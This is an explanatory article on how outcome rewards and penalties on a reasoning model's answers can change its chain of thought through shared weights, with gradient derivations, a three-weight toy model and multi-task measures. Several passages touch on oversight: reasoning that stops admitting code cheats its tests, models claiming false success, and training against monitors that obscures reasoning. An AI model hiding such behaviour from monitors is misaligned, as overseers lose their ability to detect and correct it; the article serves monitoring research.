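# How training on final answers changes a model's chain of thought through shared parameters

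## How reasoning and answers are produced and trained together

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or reasoning, before it writes a final output, or answer. Users see the answer, and most training rewards score it. Usually one network writes both parts. Developers train that network by reinforcement learning, in which the network writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the network to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the same network writes both parts, a reward computed from the answer alone (an outcome reward) can change the reasoning too. Here, spillover means such a change, measured against a training run without that reward. Spillover matters because developers read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and training that makes answers look good might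 also make the reasoning look good.

### One network, two stretches of text

The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the result. The network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are the same at every step.

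The architecture has no separate part for reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first openly released reasoning models, gives the prompt template for its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The template instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model samples the tag that closes the reasoning in the same way as every other token, then generates the answer with the whole chain of thought in its input.

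Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for the chain of thought, $o$ for the final output and $\theta$ for the weights. In the notation of Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the model samples $c$ given $q$, then $o$ given $c$ and $q$, so the probability of a whole response is

$$p_\theta(c, o \mid q) = p_\theta(c \mid q)\; p_\theta(o \mid c, q).$$

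Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities. The reasoning influences the answer because $c$ is an input to the second factor. The two factors also share $\theta$, so updating $\theta$ to adjust the second generally changes the first as well.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ over questions and the model's responses to them. The gradient of $J$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which $J$ changes as that weight increases. A training step moves all the weights a short way in the direction of the gradient.

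For a language model there is an obstacle: the reward often comes from a test suite or an answer checker, and nobody can differentiate through those. Policy-gradient methods get round it with an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average the trainer can estimate from samples. Applied to the two factors above, with a reward $r(q,o)$ that depends only on the answer, it gives

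$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(q,o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid c, q)\big)\Big].$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this kind of update as a direction in weight space that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a single number for how good the result was. The update makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

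The chain of thought isn't used to compute $r$, but $r$ still multiplies the gradient for the chain of thought. This is correct because different reasoning leads to different answers, so the probability of each piece of reasoning affects the average reward. Without this gradient term, training would only teach the model to answer well given whatever reasoning it happened to write.

In practice, trainers replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than a baseline. The most common method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight responses are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong,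 the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO assigns the response's advantage to every token in its reasoning and answer, so even a mistake that the model later corrected gets +1.73 if the final answer is right.

*VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for finer-grained feedback, lists this uniform credit among GRPO's weaknesses, along with the lack of a learning signal when all responses in a group score the same. Among GRPO's many variants, Yan and Hewitt's subtracts the average but skips the division. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, describes a variant that compares each response with the average of the others in its group and counts every generated token equally in the loss. With equal counting, a response with 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200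 of answer has about 94 percent of its loss terms in the reasoning. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains an extra network to estimate a separate value for each token, so credit is not uniform, but the final reward still reaches the reasoning.

Developers want this to happen, since it is how reasoning models learn to reason. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct final answers and the use of the tags, and placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when going back over its steps, though it was never rewarded for using the word.

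### Correctness and wording

An outcome reward may include an output penalty as well as a check for correctness. An output penalty punishes some feature of the answer's wording, whether or not the answer is right. JetBrains used one to train the version of Mellum 2 that is meant to answer briefly, without a chain of thought. In an early run, the model began to reason in the middle of its answers, with strings of "wait" and "let me think", so JetBrains reduced the reward for correct responses according to how many such words they contained. Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem had 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Their density fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21 per thousand characters, so the responses evidently became shorter as well.

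A penalty on wording can be very effective on the text it scores. The Mellum case can't show whether the effect would spread to a chain of thought, because JetBrains trained the reasoning version in a separate run with separate weights. But in a single model, rewarding correctness could make "wait" more likely in the reasoning while a penalty makes it less likely in the answer, with both changing the same $\theta$.

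A correctness reward and an output penalty can be expected to affect reasoning differently. Under a correctness reward, losing a step that the answer depends on makes the answer wrong more often and lowers the reward. Training therefore favours reasoning that helps produce correct answers, though not necessarily reasoning that people find easy to read. An output penalty doesn't depend on the reasoning in this way, because a chain of thought full of the punished word still gets the full reward if the answer omits it. If the reasoning changes anyway, the change is a by-product, either because reasoning without the word tends to precede answers without it or because the same weights produce both. This is harmless if the word is a verbal tic, but less so if the punished wording is an admission that the code cheats its tests.

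The two are not always easy to separate. A correctness check can itself be faulty, and Yan and Hewitt report that rewards based on faulty checks also produce reasoning that gives little sign of what the answer will do. Real training runs also combine rewards that score different parts of the output. In the later stages of DeepSeek-R1's training, the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward scored both the reasoning and the summary, and a third reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a poor place to look for spillover, since some of its rewards acted on the reasoning directly. Scoring only the summary also doesn't limit which tokens the update changes.

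### The question about shared weights

In July 2025, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that training answers to score well with a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a text, could put some pressure on the reasoning that leads up to those answers if the two are generated by partly shared weights, as is common in transformers.

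A model's reasoning and final answers partly share the same weights. In a plain transformer, every weight is available to every token, but some weights matter more for one kind of text than the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sharing is more literally partial, because a routing component sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Mellum 2, a model of this type, uses about 2.5 billion of its 12 billion weights on any one token.

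Korbak and colleagues named two other, less direct channels. People who rate answers may see the reasoning beside them, and their reaction to it then affects the preference model. Developers may also use the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in their training environments, which over many runs favours models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the loopholes. The paper doesn't estimate how much pressure of any of these kinds would make a model's reasoning noticeably less informative, and lists this as an open research question.

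### What people read the reasoning for

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a monitor the reasoning, actions and outputs of coding agents told to make all of a project's unit tests pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging agents that tried to subvert the tests instead. Models in such cases often openly write down what they are doing.

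Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict some property of the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues note that it depends on the reader as well as the model, so accurate reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They also distinguish it from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still reveal that the model is about to cheat. Their score multiplies two shares, the share the monitor flags among cases that have the property and the share it doesn't flag among cases that lack it. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. In their tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only the actions and answers.

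OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why the reasoning should be this revealing. Developers train answers to be helpful and harmless, but reinforcement learning leaves the chain of thought as a private space where nothing is punished, and selects whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer. Spillover would undercut the claim that this space is private, because a penalty on answers would also shape the reasoning, even though no reward scored the reasoning itself.

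### Reasoning a task requires and reasoning out of habit

How susceptible the reasoning is to such pressure probably depends on why the model produces it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from propensity. Within a single pass through a transformer, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and the number of layers is fixed. If a calculation has too many serial steps, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token, which the next pass can read starting from the first layer. So for hard enough tasks, the chain of thought serves as working memory, and some of the work must appear there. Propensity is the tendency to write out steps even when the model could do without them, which models often do. Korbak and colleagues regard monitoring that relies on propensity as useful but not generally robust.

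Even when a model needs to reason about a task, its reasoning may not reveal misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues tested models on tasks that were impossible because tools failed or information was missing, and counted it as misbehaviour when a model claimed success or hid the failure. Some of these lies did not show up in the reasoning, probably because they were simple enough to tell without it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical diagnoses and kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the answer without a chain of thought. Among the correct responses in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent and another clinical attribute at least 24 percent, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. A model may need the text to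 convert laboratory values but still take the patient's age into account in a single pass, so reasoning can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the property being monitored. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that monitoring will become dependable only where the monitored property itself takes many consecutive steps to work out.

If that is right, an output penalty should change some parts of a chain of thought much more easily than others. Removing text that the task requires makes the answer less likely to be correct, so the easiest adjustment may be to reword it. Even weak pressure might remove text that the model writes out of habit, since correctness doesn't depend on it. A remark that the solution only works because the tests are badly written may well be habitual, because the model can need a lot of reasoning to find the exploit but doesn't need to comment on it.

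## The two routes from a reward on the answer to the reasoning

A penalty on the answer's wording can change the reasoning in two ways. The first is conditional spillover. Reasoning that mentions a penalized word may make the answer more likely to mention it too, so training discourages that reasoning along with the answers it leads to. The second is parametric spillover, which happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A training step that makes the word less likely in answers therefore changes the reasoning too. The word becomes rarer in the reasoning either way, so someone reading it couldn't tell which kind of spillover was responsible. But the policy gradient has a separate term for each, so one can calculate how much each contributes to a training step.

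### Splitting the penalty's gradient

Let $f(o)$ be 1 if the answer has the punished feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty. The reward is then $r(q,o) = r_{\text{task}}(q,o) - \lambda f(o)$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the penalty contributes its own vector to the update, whatever the task reward does. The policy-gradient formula splits that vector into two parts:

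$$g_c = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)\big], \qquad g_o = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid c, q)\big].$$

The first part changes how likely the model is to write each chain of thought. The second changes how likely it is to write each answer after a given chain of thought.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, split the gradient of a correctness reward in the same way, and their training method shows what the first part does. They take a chain of thought, compute the probability that the model would follow it with the reference answer, and use that probability as the chain of thought's reward, instead of sampling an answer and checking it. If only one answer counts as correct, the average gradient is the same as with sampling, but less noisy. Similarly, a penalty on the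 answer discourages each chain of thought in proportion to the probability that the punished feature will appear in the answer that follows it.

This follows from a rule that Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) proved in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. When a program draws several random quantities and then computes losses, each quantity adds a term to the gradient equal to the gradient of its log-probability times the sum of the losses downstream of it. The answer comes after the reasoning, so a loss on the answer is downstream of every reasoning token. A loss on the reasoning alone is not downstream of the answer's tokens, so on average it adds nothing to their terms.

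To turn this into a prediction about the reasoning, choose some property of it, such as whether it mentions the word. Let $M(\theta)$ be the share of chains of thought that have the property, and let $h$ be the gradient of $M$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta$ times the whole gradient. A run without the penalty takes the same step minus the penalty's part. For a small step, the difference between the two runs is therefore

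$$\Delta M \approx \eta\, h \cdot g_c + \eta\, h \cdot g_o.$$

The first term is the conditional spillover and the second is the parametric spillover. Each is an inner product, computed by multiplying two vectors weight by weight and adding up the results. A weight contributes to $h \cdot g_o$ only if it affects both the property of the reasoning and the feature of the answer, so this term is zero when the two have no weights in common. The term $h \cdot g_c$ can be nonzero even then, because both of its vectors describe changes to the reasoning.

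### A model with three weights

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a very small model, whose reasoning and answer each either mention a certain word or don't. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The reasoning mentions the word with probability $\sigma(a+s)$. The answer mentions it with probability $\sigma(b+s+1)$ if the reasoning did, and $\sigma(b+s)$ if it didn't. The added 1 represents the answer's tendency to repeat what the reasoning contains. Weight $a$ affects only the reasoning, $b$ only the answer, and $s$ both. All three weights start at 0, and the penalty has coefficient 1.

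At the start, half of all chains of thought mention the word. The answer mentions it 50 percent of the time when the reasoning doesn't, and $\sigma(1)$, or 73.1 percent, of the time when the reasoning does. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is 0.25 at $x=0$ and $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$ at $x=1$. These numbers determine the three vectors.

- $h$: raising $a$ or $s$ increases the reasoning's mention rate at a slope of 0.25, and raising $b$ has no effect on it.
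- $g_c$: each extra mention in the reasoning makes a mention in the answer more likely by $0.731 - 0.5 = 0.231$. The gradient for $a$ and for $s$ is therefore $-0.25 \times 0.231 = -0.058$.
- $g_o$: the answer's slope is 0.25 in half of cases and 0.197 in the other half, which averages 0.223. The gradient for $b$ and for $s$ is therefore $-0.223$.

| Weight | $h$ | $g_c$ | $g_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
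| $a$ (reasoning only) | 0.25 | −0.058 | 0 |
| $b$ (answer only) | 0 | 0 | −0.223 |
| $s$ (shared) | 0.25 | −0.058 | −0.223 |

The inner products are

$$h \cdot g_c = 0.25(-0.058) + 0.25(-0.058) \approx -0.029, \qquad h \cdot g_o = 0.25(-0.223) \approx -0.056.$$

Together, the two routes change the reasoning's mention rate by about −0.085 per unit of learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the mention rate from 50 percent to about 49.15 percent. Roughly two thirds of that drop comes through the parametric route.

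The conditional part is easier to see when a trainer scores each response against the average reward, which is −0.616 over all responses. Responses whose reasoning mentions the word have an average reward of −0.731, which is 0.116 below that, and the others average −0.5, which is 0.116 above. So reasoning with the word gets slightly negative credit and reasoning without it gets slightly positive credit, even though the penalty program never checked the reasoning. Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Schulman and colleagues showed for baselines of this kind.

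### Blocking one route or both

Two obvious ways to intervene are to separate the weights and to mask credit. Credit masking withholds the penalty from the update to the reasoning tokens, which removes $g_c$.

Removing $s$ from the model leaves only $a$ to affect the reasoning, so the spillover falls to $0.25 \times 0.058 = 0.014$, all of it conditional. Masking credit while keeping $s$ leaves a spillover of 0.056, because the answer's part of the update still lowers $s$. With both changes, the spillover is zero because the penalty no longer changes any weight that affects the reasoning.

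The 0.014 figure slightly overstates the benefit of separation, because deleting $s$ ends the sharing but also removes one of the two weights through which credit reaches the reasoning. If the reasoning and the answer each had their own copy of $s$, the reasoning's copy would still respond to $g_c$ just as $a$ does, and the spillover would be 0.029. That is closer to the Mind+Face design, in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the answer, each with a full set of weights. This design removes the parametric part of the spillover but leaves all of the conditional part.

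Even the zero applies only to the first step. After that, the penalty has changed how the answer uses the reasoning, and therefore which chains of thought lead to correct answers. The task reward can then push the reasoning in a slightly different direction than it would have without the penalty.

### What sets the size

Doubling $\lambda$ doubles both parts, at least when the trainer uses the reward unchanged. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel $\lambda$ entirely. If all eight responses to a question are correct and only some contain the punished word, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and after the division a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1. Once a model gets most questions right, a penalty much smaller than the task reward may therefore determine much of the update.

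The effect also accumulates. Over ten steps with a learning rate of 1, the rate at which the toy model mentions the word falls from 62 percent to 5 percent in its answers and from 50 percent to 12 percent in its reasoning. The first step lowers the rate in the reasoning by about eight percentage points and the tenth by less than one, because by then few answers contain the word and incur the penalty.

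The balance between the two routes depends on how much the answer copies the reasoning. If the 1 in the toy model were 0, the answer would ignore the reasoning, the conditional part would vanish, and the parametric part would be 0.063. If the 1 were so large that the answer always repeated the word, the conditional part would be 0.063 and the parametric part 0.031. The parametric part shrinks because small changes to the weights hardly affect an answer that is already certain to contain the word.

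Real models vary widely in how much their answers depend on their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short at each token and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 puzzle tasks with a reward for correctness, and on 18 of the tasks this measure of dependence ended below 0.1. Where it was close to 0, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. On tasks like these, a reward that depends on which answer the model gives can exert little conditional pressure on the reasoning. A penalty on the answer's wording could still exert such pressure, because a model that settles on "7" before it starts reasoning may still draw on phrases from its reasoning when it explains the 7. The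 measure doesn't capture this copying.

The parametric part depends on the inner product of $h$ and $g_o$, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy model the cosine is −0.5. In a real network, the gradients for two pieces of text by the same model are far from random directions. If they were random, their cosine would be very near zero because the network has billions of weights, and parametric spillover would probably be tiny.

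A reward on the answer can change the reasoning through the model's last layer, which uses the same matrix at every position. A transformer converts the text so far into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the matrix turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives how an update on one token in one context changes the probabilities in another. Part of the effect is proportional to the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors. Across different samples, the average cosine between such vectors was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari also proved that if these inner products are never negative, then this part of the update, when it rewards a token, raises that token more than any other in every context. It follows, with the sign reversed, that punishing a token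 in answers lowers it in every context, including in the reasoning.

This plausibly explains why penalties on single words would spill over easily, but Tomihari compared contexts from different responses, not reasoning with answers. The lowest cosine for Qwen2.5-3B was also only 0.04, so some pairs of contexts barely interact. The rest of the effect, which comes from changes to the feature vectors, can differ much more between contexts. A model that treats its reasoning and its answer as very different kinds of text should have less overlap than one that treats them as a single long response.

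Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed a similar effect between whole responses. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses, applied one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct responses had changed, and reset the model before the next question. On some questions, the correct responses became barely more likely, or even less likely. When the researchers left out the updates that punished incorrect responses, many of these cases improved severalfold. The worst cases tended to involve a punished response that was almost right. In their theory, the damage occurs because the model represents the punished and correct text similarly. By the same logic, penalizing a phrase in the answer should affect the reasoning most where the reasoning uses that phrase in much the same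 way.

Spillover can also be weak even when every reasoning token gets full credit for the answer. Yan and Hewitt trained models to exceed a word limit stated in the prompt. The trained models exceeded it in every test case, sometimes with answers three times too long, but their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. The expression for $g_c$ suggests that once answers run long regardless of the reasoning, all chains of thought earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over another. Yan and Hewitt contrast their result with studies in which training against a monitor made the reasoning less revealing, including Drori and colleagues' *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

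### When the sign reverses

Neither part has to be negative. In the toy model, the conditional part equals $-\lambda$ times the squared length of $h$ (0.125) times the amount by which a mention in the reasoning raises the chance of a mention in the answer. If a mention in the reasoning lowers that chance, the conditional part is positive and encourages the word in the reasoning. This could happen in a model that raises a doubt in the answer only if it hasn't already dealt with it in the reasoning. With −1 in place of +1 in the toy model, the conditional part becomes +0.029, but the parametric part is still −0.056, so the word still becomes rarer overall. With −3, the two parts are +0.057 and −0.037, so the word becomes more common in the reasoning.

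The parametric part changes sign if a shared weight pushes the reasoning and the answer in opposite directions. Such a weight might control where the model puts a remark, so that raising it moves the remark from the answer to the reasoning. Replacing $b+s$ with $b-s$ in the toy model changes the parametric part to +0.056. The conditional part is still −0.029, so the reasoning's mention rate rises by 0.027 per unit of learning rate. Separate weights would do harm here, because they would remove the parametric increase and leave only the conditional decrease. Deng and colleagues also found mixed signs in practice. For one of their three models, some correct responses gained more when the update also penalized the incorrect ones.

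Two objectives have a gradient conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, so that a step for one harms the other. In the original toy model, but not in the version with $b-s$, the penalty on the answer conflicts with the goal of keeping the word in the reasoning.

### What the correctness reward does at the same time

The task reward is also meant to change the reasoning, and it does so through the same two terms, so it can offset a penalty. Suppose that mentioning the word in the reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by $\delta$, and that nothing else in the toy model affects correctness. The task reward then raises the reasoning's mention rate by $0.125\,\delta$ per unit of learning rate. To cancel the whole spillover of 0.085, $\delta$ must be about 0.68 if the penalty for the word is as large as the reward for a correct answer, or about 0.07 if the penalty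 is a tenth as large. Text that the task requires can easily exceed the second value, but a habitual remark has a $\delta$ of zero, so the task reward does nothing to offset its penalty. The spillover is the same for both kinds of text, because it is measured against a run with the same task reward, but they differ in whether the word actually disappears.

A correctness reward doesn't reliably protect informative reasoning either. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training on geometry problems led Qwen2.5-3B to write concrete calculations that its answers depended on, but on matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. Because these losses occurred without any penalty on wording, spillover from such a penalty is measured against a run without it.

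### Beyond one small step

The formula for $\Delta M$ is a straight-line approximation. In the toy model it works well for quite large steps. At a learning rate of 1, it predicts a drop of 0.085, and the actual drop is 0.084. But at a learning rate of 10, it predicts a drop of 0.85, which is impossible for a rate that starts at 0.5.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the same approximation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to estimate how training on one example affects a model's error on another. On a network with 240,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. That is encouraging for single steps, though the network was tiny by current standards and learned from labelled examples. Tomihari argues that the neglected terms are also small enough to ignore in reinforcement learning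 for language models, because learning rates are small. But Zhou and colleagues trained their models for 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and both gradients change during training. One therefore can't predict the result of a whole run from a measurement at the start, and would have to recompute the inner products throughout training and add them up.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers keep a running average of past gradients and divide each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move further than they would under plain gradient descent. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the toy model, $a$ and $s$ would then fall equally. Removing $s$ would leave half the spillover, and so would masking credit. Under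 plain gradient descent, removing $s$ leaves 17 percent and masking credit leaves 66 percent. With Adam, the two parts also no longer simply add, because Adam rescales the total gradient, including the task reward's share.

Plain gradient descent may be a more realistic assumption than it seems. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that it matches or beats AdamW in reinforcement learning for language models. With the model Qwen3-8B, it averaged 70.0 percent across six benchmarks, compared with 69.5 percent for AdamW. It also changed fewer than 0.02 percent of the weights, while AdamW changed about 9 percent. An experimenter could therefore test the formula under the conditions it assumes without badly hurting the model's performance, although spillover might differ when updates change so few weights. The paper also found that, in reinforcement learning, AdamW's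 running average of past gradients had a cosine of about zero with the newest gradient. The inner products for the current batch may therefore be of little use for predicting the step that AdamW takes.

Many training runs add a KL term, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the model it started as. The term has no effect on the first step, when the two are identical, but it changes where training ends up. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible policy is then the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result with the weight of the KL term, $\beta$, written out. Applied to an output penalty alone, it gives

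$$p^*(c,o \mid q) \propto p_0(c,o \mid q)\, e^{-\lambda f(o)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model.

The weights don't appear in this expression, so the optimum doesn't depend on which of them are shared. A chain of thought becomes less likely only to the extent that the punished feature tends to follow it. If training reached this optimum, all the remaining spillover would be conditional. For the toy model with $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the word appears in 44 percent of chains of thought at the optimum, and this figure stays above 35 percent however weak the KL term is. Ten training steps without a KL term reduced it to 12 percent. Much of that extra drop doesn't raise the reward, and a KL term would push against it.

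A real network may never reach the optimum, and shared weights can make it harder to approach. Many trainers also omit the KL term. Zhou and colleagues did so because recent studies had suggested that removing it has no significant impact, but in the toy model, removing it greatly changes how much of the reasoning remains.

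## Measuring how far two objectives pull on the same weights

Parametric spillover depends on how much an output penalty and the reasoning rely on the same weights. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have long tried to measure this kind of overlap. Their networks usually have a shared trunk, which converts the input into an internal representation, and a small head for each task, which converts that representation into the task's output. A network that processes photographs of rooms might have one head that estimates distances and another that labels objects. Training on either task changes the trunk, which affects the other task.

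Tasks trained together can help or harm each other. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to recognize facial attributes in pairs. For one attribute, the best partner improved accuracy by 8.4 percent compared with a random partner, and the worst reduced it by 6.2 percent. The effect can also depend on network size. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, trained image classifiers on photographs and sketches together. Small networks did worse than networks of the same size trained on only one kind of image, but larger ones did better.

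Writing the reasoning and writing the answer can be treated as two tasks for one network. They share more parameters than two tasks usually do, because they use the same output head. Unusually, the answer task also takes the reasoning as input. The measures below ignore that link, so they can estimate parametric spillover but not conditional spillover. The gradients to compare are $g_o$, the penalty's gradient through the answer tokens, and $h$, the gradient of some property of the reasoning, such as how often it mentions a word.

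### Cosines and lookahead steps

The simplest measure is the cosine between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and the gradients conflict when it is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict isn't harmful on its own, because a small step along the average gradient still improves the tasks' average. It is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. A step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their gradients predict. Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the component that conflicts with the other.

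Fifty and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, inter-task affinity. They take a training step on task A, moving only the shared weights, then measure task B's loss on the same batch of examples and restore the old weights:

$$Z_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{L_B(\text{after the step on } A)}{L_B(\text{before it})}.$$

A positive value means the step on A helped B. Unlike the cosine, affinity is asymmetric, so A may help B more than B helps A.

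The toy model with three weights shows how the two measures differ. To compute an affinity, let the reasoning's "loss" be the share of chains of thought that don't mention the word. This share starts at 0.5, and one step on the answer's part of the penalty, with a learning rate of 1, raises it to 0.556, so the affinity is $1 - 0.556/0.5 = -0.11$. The table compares this case with two variants.

| Case | Cosine | Affinity | Fall in the reasoning's mention rate |
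|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.50 | −0.11 | 5.6 points |
| Penalty twice as large | −0.50 | −0.22 | 11.0 points |
| 99 answer-only weights instead of one | −0.07 | −0.11 | 5.6 points |

Doubling the penalty nearly doubles the spillover but leaves the cosine unchanged. Adding weights that affect only the answer moves the cosine toward zero but leaves the spillover per step unchanged, because these weights lengthen the penalty's gradient without affecting the reasoning. The word also disappears from the answers sooner, so the spillover over a whole run would be smaller. A real network has billions of weights, so a cosine near zero doesn't show that spillover is negligible.

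A lookahead step directly measures the change in the reasoning. It accounts for the gradients' lengths and the curvature of the loss. It also works with any optimizer. With AdamW, for example, an experimenter can restore the same saved state, including the running averages, before each of two steps, one with the penalty on the answer tokens and one without it.

Measuring the result is harder, because one step usually changes the reasoning very little. Suppose a step lowers a mention rate from 50 to 49.9 percent. To measure the drop with a standard error half its size, an experimenter would need about two million fresh chains of thought from each version of the model. The experimenter could use much less computation by keeping one set of chains and weighting each by how much more or less likely the step has made it.

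In Fifty and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of lookahead was modest. They used affinities to decide which tasks should share a network. The resulting networks were more accurate than those chosen by cosine on facial attributes, but the two methods did equally well on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor-scene tasks. Selecting partners by affinity also gave one of the nine attributes the worst possible partner. Affinities changed during training, and groupings based on only the first, middle or last quarter of a run were worse than groupings based on all of it. Measuring every tenth step worked as well as measuring every step. Doubling the learning rate changed which tasks belonged together, so affinities depend on the training run as well as the tasks.

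### Conflict counts and final performance

Royer and colleagues tested whether gradient conflicts predict how well a network performs. They weighted all tasks equally and measured the percentage of task pairs in each epoch whose gradients had a negative cosine. Models with many conflicts usually performed poorly, for instance early in training. When conflicts were less common, their number had little to do with performance. Conflicts often increased towards the end of training while the loss was still falling.

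Part of that increase follows from algebra. When training on a sum of losses converges, the gradients of those losses add up to zero. With two tasks, the gradients must then be exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, unless both are zero. So conflict late in training may only mean that training has converged to a trade-off between the tasks.

The count also depended heavily on training settings. On Taskonomy, varying the learning rate produced more than 25 times as much variance in the count as varying the network's width. Comparisons between pairs within a run were more reliable. In a collection of six kinds of image, quick line drawings stood out both for their conflicts with the other kinds and for how joint training affected performance.

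We therefore can't infer from the number of negative cosines during a training run how much the reasoning will have changed by the end. The inner product is still a valid estimate for one small step, which follows from calculus. Final accuracy is also a different kind of outcome from spillover. A network that loses accuracy on a task keeps getting a training signal to recover it, perhaps by another method, but no reward restores a habitual remark that has disappeared from the reasoning.

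Newer tests of single updates are more encouraging. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) examines models that both interpret and generate images. The predicted changes in one task's loss, calculated from the gradients, had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual changes. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from different questions in the same batch of GRPO training. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5 percent) conflicted, and the batches with the most conflict tended to improve the model less on a validation set. However, unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time, so whether a single pair conflicts probably means little.

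*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) did find that cosines predicted the benefit of training two tasks together, with a correlation of 0.71. The experiments used small networks that predict properties of molecules. When Zhang and Cheng reduced the share of molecules that two tasks had in common in one dataset to below about 30 percent, the cosines no longer reflected how the properties were related. Reasoning and answers easily exceed this overlap, because they come from responses to the same questions.

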